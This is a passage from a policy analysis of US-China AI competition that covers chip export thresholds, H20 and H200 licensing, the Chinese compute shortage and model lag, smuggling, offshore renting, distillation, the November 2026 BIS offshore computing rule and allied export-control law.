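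A lead would also make it safer for Washington to restrain itself. In the stag hunt above, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Suppose the United States were far enough ahead to notice cheating and recover, and so got 1 instead. Restraint would then be worth 3p + 1, and Washington would need to be only 50 per cent confident of Chinese restraint, down from 67 per cent. Reliable inspections could have the same effect.

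The same lead makes an agreement less attractive to China. If both sides stopped where they were, China would remain behind, so it might value mutual restraint at less than 4. If that value fell below 3, China would do better by racing, no matter what it expected Washington to do. The United States would have to offer something in return for restraint, such as access to chips or a share in the benefits of American AI.

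China would also have to believe that a more powerful United States would keep its side of the bargain. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers think Washington tends to seek talks when its technological lead is small and rely on pressure when the lead is large. Others doubt that Congress or a later president would honour an agreement. Trump gave them more reason for suspicion in September when he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

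The talks of 2026 do not show which side is right. They resumed when many estimates put the best Chinese models well under a year behind. Geopolitechs cites CAISI's estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 and an average of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. That timing suggests a narrow gap can lead Washington to talk. But the talks also followed the announcement of Mythos, an American model that alarmed governments because it was ahead of all others. McGuire himself supports limited talks, which he thinks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, though he told the same panel that the September results might be close to the most the current relationship allows.

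## Whether chip controls keep Chinese AI behind

For chip controls to slow Chinese AI, a threshold has to keep a chip out of China, Chinese companies have to end up with less compute, their developers have to train and serve less because of it, and their models have to fall behind as a result. There is good evidence that Chinese companies are short of compute, but much less evidence that the shortage has put their best models far behind.

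### What the thresholds let through

Nvidia could easily avoid the October 2022 rule's restrictions by slowing only a chip's connection to other chips and keeping its arithmetic speed. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on one of these altered chips, the H800. R1's success in January 2025 was therefore not evidence that Chinese developers could manage without American chips.

The TPP scores in this table follow from Nvidia's published speeds.

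| Chip | Approximate TPP | Connection (gigabytes a second) | Sale to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | Legal without a licence until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

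The October 2023 rule replaced the connection test with the two thresholds given earlier, one on TPP alone and one on TPP with performance density. It also set a lower band, in which an exporter needed a licence or had to notify BIS before a sale. This band began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below both export-control thresholds, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9. To do this, Nvidia cut arithmetic speed by about 85 per cent compared with the H100, but it made the memory slightly faster. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, and the processor is often idle while they load. The H20 could therefore run a finished model well even though it was a poor chip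 for training one. Because TPP does not include memory speed, the threshold restricted training much more than inference.

### From the H20 to the H200

BIS closed this gap in April 2025 with an "is-informed" letter that required a licence for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or connection speeds. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell. In July the administration changed its mind and promised licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China.

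By then Beijing had become the obstacle to sales. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which the company denied, and discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. White House officials reportedly thought Huawei was close to matching Nvidia anyway. They judged its CloudMatrix 384 system equal to Nvidia's NVL72 and expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted these reports in a letter to Lutnick and objected that Huawei was getting around the controls by linking ever larger numbers of weaker chips.

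BIS changed its licensing policy on 13 January 2026, and now considers applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions:

- Exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
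- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
- Chinese buyers must screen their own customers and follow export compliance procedures.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The government collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China.

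The government had thus gone from taking 15 per cent of revenue to charging a 25 per cent tariff. Many in Congress disliked the change of policy. Eight days after the rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict exports of certain AI chips to China (Roll Call, 2026).

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the new policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. These ratios come from dividing a total processing performance (TPP) of about 56,000, roughly that of Nvidia's B300, by the TPP of the H20 and the H200, respectively. They describe chips that Nvidia may sell to China with permission, but hardly any of those chips arrived there for most of 2026.

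A Commerce Department official told Congress in February that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, still spoke of "minimal exports", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. Even then, most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

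The American side of the count comes from a House Foreign Affairs Committee report described in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Most of the Chinese side comes from anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

| Stage | Number of chips | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to Chinese-linked companies | More than 3.4 million | WFTV |
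| BIS approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 | WFTV |
| Beijing might let in, as of July | Fewer than 200,000 | CNA |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 | CNA |
| Several large internet companies had received | About 10,000 each | CNA |

The American approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon has identified all three companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

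On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said Nvidia had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

These numbers don't fit together well. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, three times as much as a year earlier. The older price was about $37,500 a chip, so $2.4 billion would have bought about 64,000 chips. That is consistent with several companies having received 10,000 each, but 600,000 chips would have cost more than $20 billion. Either Nvidia recorded most of those sales outside China, or the anonymous sources gave too high a number.

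By any of these figures, Washington approved over four times as many chips as Beijing was reportedly willing to let in. American law still blocked Nvidia's best chips, but China's limit on the H200 was tighter than America's in 2026.

### How much compute China lacks

Two estimates of the compute gap recur in the American debate, and Anthropic cites both in its May 2026 paper. Anthropic produced neither estimate, but it chose them to support stricter controls on its competitors.

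The first compares the product plans of Huawei and Nvidia. It finds that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, measured in TPP, and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's production could still grow, because its share would halve if it increased output by 50 per cent while Nvidia tripled its own. The comparison also relies on plans, which either company may miss, and TPP leaves out memory and software. Huawei's real position is probably worse than the percentages suggest, because China cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities.

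The other estimate, the elevenfold American advantage mentioned earlier, is a projection that assumes tighter controls, so it does not measure what the existing ones have achieved. It is also far below the ratio of 25 to 1 that Huawei's 4 per cent implies. The two figures are compatible because Nvidia sells its chips worldwide, and Chinese companies have other domestic suppliers as well as the Nvidia chips they already own.

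The White House officials who favoured H200 sales seem to have had a much higher opinion of Huawei. But their own figures suggest that Huawei can match Nvidia's best system and still fall far short of supplying a country of China's size. A CloudMatrix 384 needs 384 Huawei chips to do what an NVL72 does with 72 of Nvidia's. If "a few million" means three million 910Cs, they would match about 560,000 Blackwell chips, only slightly more than the 500,000 a year that Washington agreed to let the UAE import.

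Prices and orders are better evidence of a shortage than statements from interested parties. Besides the tripled price of H200 servers, CNA's source reported that servers with banned Blackwell chips were offered at more than 20 million yuan each. Chinese customers have also rushed to buy the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia can still sell them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, and total Chinese orders exceeded six million. Nvidia expected to make at most three million for the whole world in 2027. One source said Nvidia had told partners they might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they asked for.

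A similar card, the RTX 6000D, had attracted little interest in 2025. Buyers thought it too expensive for what it could do and hoped Washington would soon allow something better. They now want the newer card mainly for inference, which suggests the shortage affects how many users Chinese companies can serve as well as what they can train.

The Chinese government is responsible for some of the shortage, so export controls shouldn't be credited with all of it. Officials told companies that they could get limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference. Several hundred thousand chips reportedly sit in a Hong Kong warehouse while companies pay triple for servers.

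### How far behind the models are

The usual way to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones is to take a Chinese model's test score and see how much earlier an American model first reached it.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models with the frontier | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Performance on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
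| Epoch AI, average | Chinese models with the best American ones | About 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 with the best American models | About 8 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests and models. Open-weight models can come from any country, although the strongest are now Chinese. A comparison based on open-weight models leaves out any better model that a Chinese company keeps closed, which would make China's lag look longer than it is. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are moving towards keeping their best models closed. But the lag can also look shorter than it is, because American developers hold back models too, and a follower that trains its models with well-known benchmarks in mind can raise their scores more than their ability.

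A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In the simulated break-in described earlier, Kimi K3 got only about 60 per cent as far as the leading American models. When the best models improve quickly, a country can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability widens.

None of the estimates shows Chinese models falling steadily further behind. DeepSeek matched o1 after a little more than four months, and estimates of the gap from 2026 range from four to eight months. The estimates are few and use different methods, so a moderate increase in the gap could easily have gone unnoticed.

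### How a large compute gap can produce a small lag

A simple model shows why an elevenfold advantage in chips might not put China years behind. A developer's effective compute is the amount of processing it can buy multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. At the rates given earlier, the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, and the compute that developers use doubles every six to ten months. If efficiency and processing each double every eight months, effective compute doubles every four months.

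Suppose Chinese developers improve at the same rate as American ones but always have R times less compute. They reach the current American level once their effective compute has grown by a factor of R, which takes

lag in months = 4 × log₂ R

For R = 11, the lag is about 14 months. The earlier figure of 28 months assumed that China's chip supply stayed constant while its methods improved.

The same formula also gives R from the lag. A lag of four months implies that R is 2, and a lag of eight months implies that it is 4. The best Chinese models therefore perform as if their developers had between a quarter and a half of the American compute, which is much more than an eleventh.

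Several things could explain the difference. National totals are a poor guide to the compute behind any one model, because American companies use much of theirs to serve customers. China can partly make up for having fewer chips by saving the best ones for training, which is what Beijing wanted companies to do with the H200. Followers can also skip many experiments, because they learn from published papers and rivals' products which ideas are worth trying. And Chinese developers get more help from American technology than the legal sales suggest, through smuggled chips, offshore data centres and distillation. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

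The elevenfold figure applies to a future in which Washington has tightened its rules. Chinese companies are building their 2026 models with chips acquired over several years, including H800s and H20s that they bought legally, so a shortage in 2026 will mainly affect models from 2027 and later.

The best model's test score also doesn't capture many of the effects of a chip shortage. A company with too few chips may train one excellent model and then be unable to offer it to many customers, or have to charge more for it. The best model may matter most to a government that cares mainly about military or scientific breakthroughs. But if the gains from AI go to whoever uses it most widely, the millions of graphics cards that Chinese companies cannot get matter more.

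### Three ways to read the evidence

Four years after the controls began, the best Chinese models are only months behind, and critics say this shows that the controls have failed. The critics are right if the aim was to keep China a couple of years behind in AI models, which was Raimondo's round figure for the lead in 2023. But a small lag does not show that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. The restrictions were also looser in practice than on paper. For most of the period, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 or the H20, and they could rent still better chips abroad until the rule of November 2026.

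Anthropic thinks the lag would be smaller still, or gone, if China could buy freely. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". When BIS issued the November rule on offshore computing, Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China". Such remarks are persuasive because Chinese executives gain little by making American policy look effective, although they too want the rules relaxed and so have a reason to stress the damage. Together with the prices, the remarks make it likely that the controls have slowed Chinese developers somewhat, but this evidence is not precise enough to show whether the delay is one month or twelve.

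Nvidia argues that the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said the controls had cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Nvidia wants its lost business back, but some facts support its argument. Huawei has gained customers, and Beijing now turns away American chips that Chinese companies want, which suggests that lifting the controls would no longer restore China's old dependence on American chips.

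However, Anthropic points out that China began its main programmes to build up a chip industry years before 2022. How much the ban on Nvidia's chips helps Huawei today depends more on what limits Huawei's sales. The ban would help greatly if Huawei lacked customers, but the orders for the RTX PRO 5500 suggest that China has far more demand for AI chips than anyone can supply, so Huawei can probably sell whatever it makes. In that case, its sales are limited mainly by how many good chips Chinese factories can produce, which depends on the separate restrictions on chipmaking machines. The chip ban may still help Huawei in the long run by assuring investors that new factories will have customers.

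### What would settle the argument

The formula above gives a rough test of the claim that compute holds China back. Each time the American advantage in compute doubles, the lag should grow by about four months, after a delay of perhaps a year while developers train new models. If Huawei were China's only source of new chips, the fall in Huawei's output from 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent would double that advantage. If the advantage doubled but the lag stayed between four and eight months through 2028, compute would matter much less than supporters of the controls believe.

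To be fair to both sides, the test would have to count all the compute that Chinese developers use, including chips they rent abroad or smuggle in. Otherwise, a stable lag might only mean that they had found another source of compute. Published estimates of the lag differ by four months, so the test would also need one consistent measure, preferably based on benchmarks that developers had not seen.

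Beijing could provide a second test by releasing the H200s in Hong Kong. If Chinese models closed some of the gap over the following year while the other routes stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the shortage had been holding them back. If Huawei had to cut prices or production when the H200s arrived, the ban had been protecting it from competition. If it still sold everything it could make, the American chip controls had given it little extra business, and the controls on chipmaking machines would matter more.

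## How Chinese developers get around the controls

A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced Nvidia chip can buy a smuggled one, rent one in another country, or train its own model on an American model's answers, which is called distillation. Smuggling is a crime under American law. Renting was widely thought to be legal until BIS issued its offshore computing rule in November 2026. Distillation usually breaks the American developer's terms of service, but chip controls don't prevent it because it involves no transfer of chips.

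### Smuggled chips

Before the November rule, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy the best American AI chips without a licence, but overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies could not, as CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains. Smugglers therefore needed a buyer with no visible Chinese owner. The buyer ordered servers for a local data centre, and someone then shipped them on to China. BIS may never have heard of the original sale, because it didn't require a licence.

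In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. The prosecutors allege a smuggling scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers. At the late-2025 Chinese price of $37,500 a chip, that sum would buy about 67,000 H200s. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 would have bought about 64,000. If the allegation is right, this one scheme was about as large as three months of licensed sales. But prosecutors have yet to prove the charges in court, and the servers that reached China may have been worth less than $2.5 billion.

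The case against Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, rests on less evidence. It rents Chinese customers computing power from chips in South-East Asian data centres, and the authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether it also sent chips to China. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In late November 2026 Washington blacklisted the company and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries. Officials can do this without a trial, so the listing reflects only their suspicion. Megaspeed says it complies with the law, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026).

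*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made deals worth $12 billion. That figure is a poor measure of smuggling because chips that stay in Malaysia while a Chinese company rents them are offshore compute, and become contraband only if someone moves them to China.

Some banned chips reach China, though nobody has a reliable count of how many. The Blackwell servers offered for sale there, described earlier, are one sign of this. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, and once joked that a Grace Blackwell system weighing nearly 1.8 tonnes would not fit in a pocket. Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether or not the buyer later diverts it.

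### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that rents computing power sends its data and code over the internet to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and receives a trained model or its answers in return. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity this way was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2025 BIS warned cloud providers that training models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military-intelligence or weapons use. It did not ban the practice, and that month it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

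The trade grew quickly. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power. Private leases are hard to count, so the true share could be well above or below that.

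Under the formula from the previous section, if Chinese developers lost 24 per cent of their compute and could not replace it, their best models would fall behind by a further 4 × log₂(1/0.76) months, or roughly seven weeks. The delay could be longer, because rented chips include some of Nvidia's best, which are the most useful for training. It could also be shorter, if companies moved their training to chips in China and served fewer customers.

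### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This works best late in training, when a model that already has broad knowledge learns to reason, write code or use tools. The original developer paid for the experiments that found good ways to do these things, and the copier gets the results for the price of querying the model.

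In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distillation. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo that described industrial-scale campaigns, mostly based in China, to distil American models.

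If each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the total would be 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Distillation on this scale could not replace the main stage of training, but it could noticeably improve a model in the later stages, for which developers use much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, so its figures do little to explain how DeepSeek kept up.

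Outsiders can't check most of this. The account records belong to the American developers, who would gain from measures against their Chinese competitors, and the White House memo is independent confirmation only if officials had evidence of their own. Researchers can test whether a Chinese model phrases its answers like Claude or calls itself ChatGPT, but a model can also pick up these habits from ordinary web pages, because the web is now full of chatbot text. DeepSeek has said that this happened to V3 and that the company did not copy deliberately. Better evidence would come from the accused company's training data, or from unusual patterns that an American developer had planted in its own model's answers and later found in a rival's model.

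Some Chinese companies probably distil American models, since the method is cheap and well known. This saves them an unknown number of months, and the November rule does not prevent it.

### What the November rule requires

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect when it was published three days later. BIS described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they knew of no earlier BIS rule that had come from outside BIS.

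The main provision, a new § 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP scores of all the chips in question. A restricted company is one with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

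An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure already counts each multiplication and addition separately, so

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A restricted company can therefore use up to 757 H100s at a data centre without triggering this control. The limit is lower for newer chips. National Law Review puts it at 334 for Nvidia's B200 and 223 for its B300.

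The threshold is low compared with a frontier training cluster in 2026, which has about 100,000 GPUs, but less so by 2024 standards. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours. An H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the same run would take about five months on 757 H100s. The rule sets no time limit on rentals below the threshold, because TPP measures how fast chips work rather than the total work they do.

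Under export law, a supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. Under the rule, a supplier should also obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns those customers, so it can no longer protect itself by not asking. If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

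Data-centre operators are also liable. If an operator bought its chips lawfully and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. The rule also covers rental through an intermediary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that compute counts if a customer from an unrestricted country uses it to train models for a Chinese company, or merely to provide models to one.

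Chinese companies could also get advanced chips by designing their own and having a foreign foundry make them. A rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives foundries fewer ways to treat such chips as uncontrolled. A foundry now generally needs a licence to ship an advanced chip in the controlled class if BIS has not approved or authorised the chip's designer.

### How a buyer might divide its demand

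A Chinese company that wants more than 757 H100s could try renting a few hundred from each of several data centres. To address this, the rule adds up the chips in "linked data centres", which are facilities with physical or digital connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. BIS also now interprets a 2023 rule as covering any restricted company that uses more than half of a data centre's compute. The table applies both tests to invented cases.

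| Restricted companies' use | Licence needed? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company rents 700 of 10,000 H100s at one site | No | 11.1 million TPP, and under half the site |
| One company rents 800 of the same 10,000 | Yes | 12.7 million TPP |
| One company rents 600 of 1,000 H100s at one site | Yes, as BIS reads the 2023 rule | Over half the site |
| One company rents 500 H100s at each of two large linked sites | Yes | 15.8 million TPP together |
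| One company rents 500 H100s at each of two large unconnected sites | No | 7.9 million TPP at each |
| Two unrelated companies rent 500 H100s each at one large site | Unclear | 15.8 million TPP if BIS adds them together |

Whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers combined matters most to large operators. The rule refers to access for "companies", in the plural, which suggests that BIS will add their use together, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the point unresolved. If each customer had its own allowance, a data centre with 60,000 H100s could lease 757 to each of 39 Chinese companies, nearly half its capacity in total, without a licence.

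Dividing the chips among unconnected sites works much better for inference than for training. Chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, so a company that spreads them over ten sites must connect the sites and accept slow communication between them. The connection would probably also make them linked data centres. Inference is easy to divide because each user's question is a separate job. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and have 7,000 chips for serving customers.

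The licence requirement depends on what each operator knows. A tenant could exploit this by renting chips from several operators and connecting them with its own software. Each operator would see only its own share, so BIS might have trouble holding any of them responsible. The rule does make it harder to hide behind subsidiaries, because suppliers have to ask about indirect ownership.

### The five countries and the exemptions

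The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and it can add others. Singapore replied that it does not condone companies using Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

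Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on the chips, the parties and the destination. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. It still needs a licence if it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies there. The UAE's government and certain companies can also still receive AI chips without a licence, which BIS first allowed in July 2026, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the data-centre control still applies to them.

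The rule exempts data centres that supply restricted companies only with computing for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or posts to users. The operator or supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption spares social media and shopping companies, but its definition of a recommender system excludes anything that generates new content. The same GPUs can rank videos or train a language model, so enforcing that limit depends on how well the operator can see what its tenant is running.

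The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. It therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power from them, an arrangement Chung prefers to chip sales.

### The February deadline

Operators that already supply a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, not just apply for one, if they want to continue. BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. It has not said what criteria it will use or what happens to operators whose applications are still pending on that date. The rule does not define "significant volume", though lawyers assume it means the 12 million threshold.

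BIS also maintains that renting most of a data centre to a Chinese company has needed a licence since 2023, and it invites companies that did so to report themselves. Its earlier published advice, however, was that renting out compute was not an export. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority for every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud access, which suggests it once thought it needed a new law. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. A court could therefore strike down part of the rule, though an operator that depends on Nvidia for its next chips may not want to sue.

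### Enforcement

The rule's first effect was that Nvidia, as a precaution, reportedly put orders on hold in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia by 26 November, until Washington explained how to get licences. American-owned operators were apparently exempt. The hold shows that the rule can stop new shipments quickly. The rule is harder to enforce for chips already in Malaysian data centres, because someone has to find out who is using them.

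According to Mint, Washington is sending more export-control officers to its embassies, and they will spend the months before the deadline checking who owns Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The historian Chris Miller told Mint that even "half-hearted enforcement" would make the rule a big change. He has a point about large operators, which need Nvidia's next generation of chips and so must avoid an American blacklist, but a small company that exists only to resell one shipment has much less to lose from being blacklisted.

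Penalties have usually come years after the violations. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for shipping chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company in 2021 and 2022, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, settled in July 2025 over sales that had ended in 2020. Bosch, which reported its own violations, paid half the value of what it had shipped to Huawei. These fines are large enough to worry established companies, but a developer that trains a model on illegal chips this year will have replaced that model several times before regulators impose such a fine.

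Enforcement also depends on relations with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department had been slow to act against Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Huang resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump intervened. Rush Doshi, a China adviser to President Biden, believes the controversy around Huang produced the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. If he is right, officials may lose interest in the rule once the controversy fades. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", which gives Trump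 another reason to enforce the rule lightly if he wants to protect the trade truce.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require a way of verifying the location of advanced AI chips sold abroad. Proposals for the Commerce Department to track chips were still pending in the Senate when the rule came out. One method uses the time a message takes to travel. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a computer in Kuala Lumpur gets the answer within 5 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. Delaying the answer only makes a chip look further away, so a smuggler would have to steal the key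 to make it look nearer.

If somebody disconnected a chip, it would stop responding to location checks, and BIS would know that it was missing but not where it had gone. Chips already sold would also need an update before they could be checked. Location checks would not detect offshore renting, in which the chip stays where its owner said it would be and a Chinese developer uses it remotely.

It would be most useful against smuggling that the rule itself may encourage. If Malaysian operators have to drop their Chinese tenants by February, some will own idle chips that are worth far more in China than in Malaysia. Mint expects some of this capacity to go to American companies but warns of a rush to smuggle the chips across the border.

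## Whether allied governments can act together

The offshore computing rule covers chips that American companies design. To make comparable chips at home, China needs machines from the Netherlands and Japan, and advanced memory for its processors, which South Korean companies are best at making. According to CSIS, Gina Raimondo said in December 2024 that she had to make sure China could not "just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans".

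The number of governments that have to agree depends on the product. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV lithography machines, so a Dutch ban is enough to keep new ones out of China. ASML and Nikon, a Japanese company, both make immersion machines, the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) type, which shine light through water to sharpen the pattern. If only the Dutch banned these, Chinese factories could turn to Nikon. American and Japanese companies both make etching machines, so a ban by one country would shift much of its business in China to the other.

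A control can also fail because a country's own companies move production abroad. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for sales of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese companies shifted production to their South Korean subsidiaries, because Japan had no equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule.

### From COCOM to Wassenaar

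During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which lasted until 1994. Members kept common lists of goods to withhold from communist countries, and any member could generally block another's request for an exception.

COCOM still relied on each member to police its own companies. In 1987 American intelligence discovered that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, was breaking the rules by supplying propeller-milling machines to the Soviet submarine programme. Under pressure from its allies, Japan strengthened its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, according to CSIS. Japan used the same Act in 2023 to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

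COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is much weaker. Its 42 members agree on lists of goods, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. Adding an item requires consensus, can usually happen only once a year, and can take up to three years even when things go well. Russia is a member and, according to the European Commission, has blocked controls on emerging technologies. Under its founding document, the arrangement will not target any state or group of states, so it could not openly aim a control at China even if every member wanted to. Some governments now coordinate informally without Russia, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one".

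### What allied law allows

Without a working common body, each ally has to rely on its own laws. The CSIS survey of March 2025 compares the powers those laws grant. In the table, WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.

| Country | Can list goods beyond the international lists? | Can restrict named buyers? | End uses it can control | Services it can control | Can control foreign-made goods as Washington does? |
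| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Yes | Yes | WMD, military, advanced chipmaking in China | WMD and advanced chipmaking in China | Yes |
| Netherlands and Germany | Yes | Only through sanctions | WMD, military, cyber-surveillance | WMD and some military uses | No |
| Japan | Yes | Mainly those linked to WMD | WMD and some military uses | WMD | No |
| South Korea | Yes, if a group of countries agrees | Those under UN sanctions | WMD and some military uses | WMD | No |
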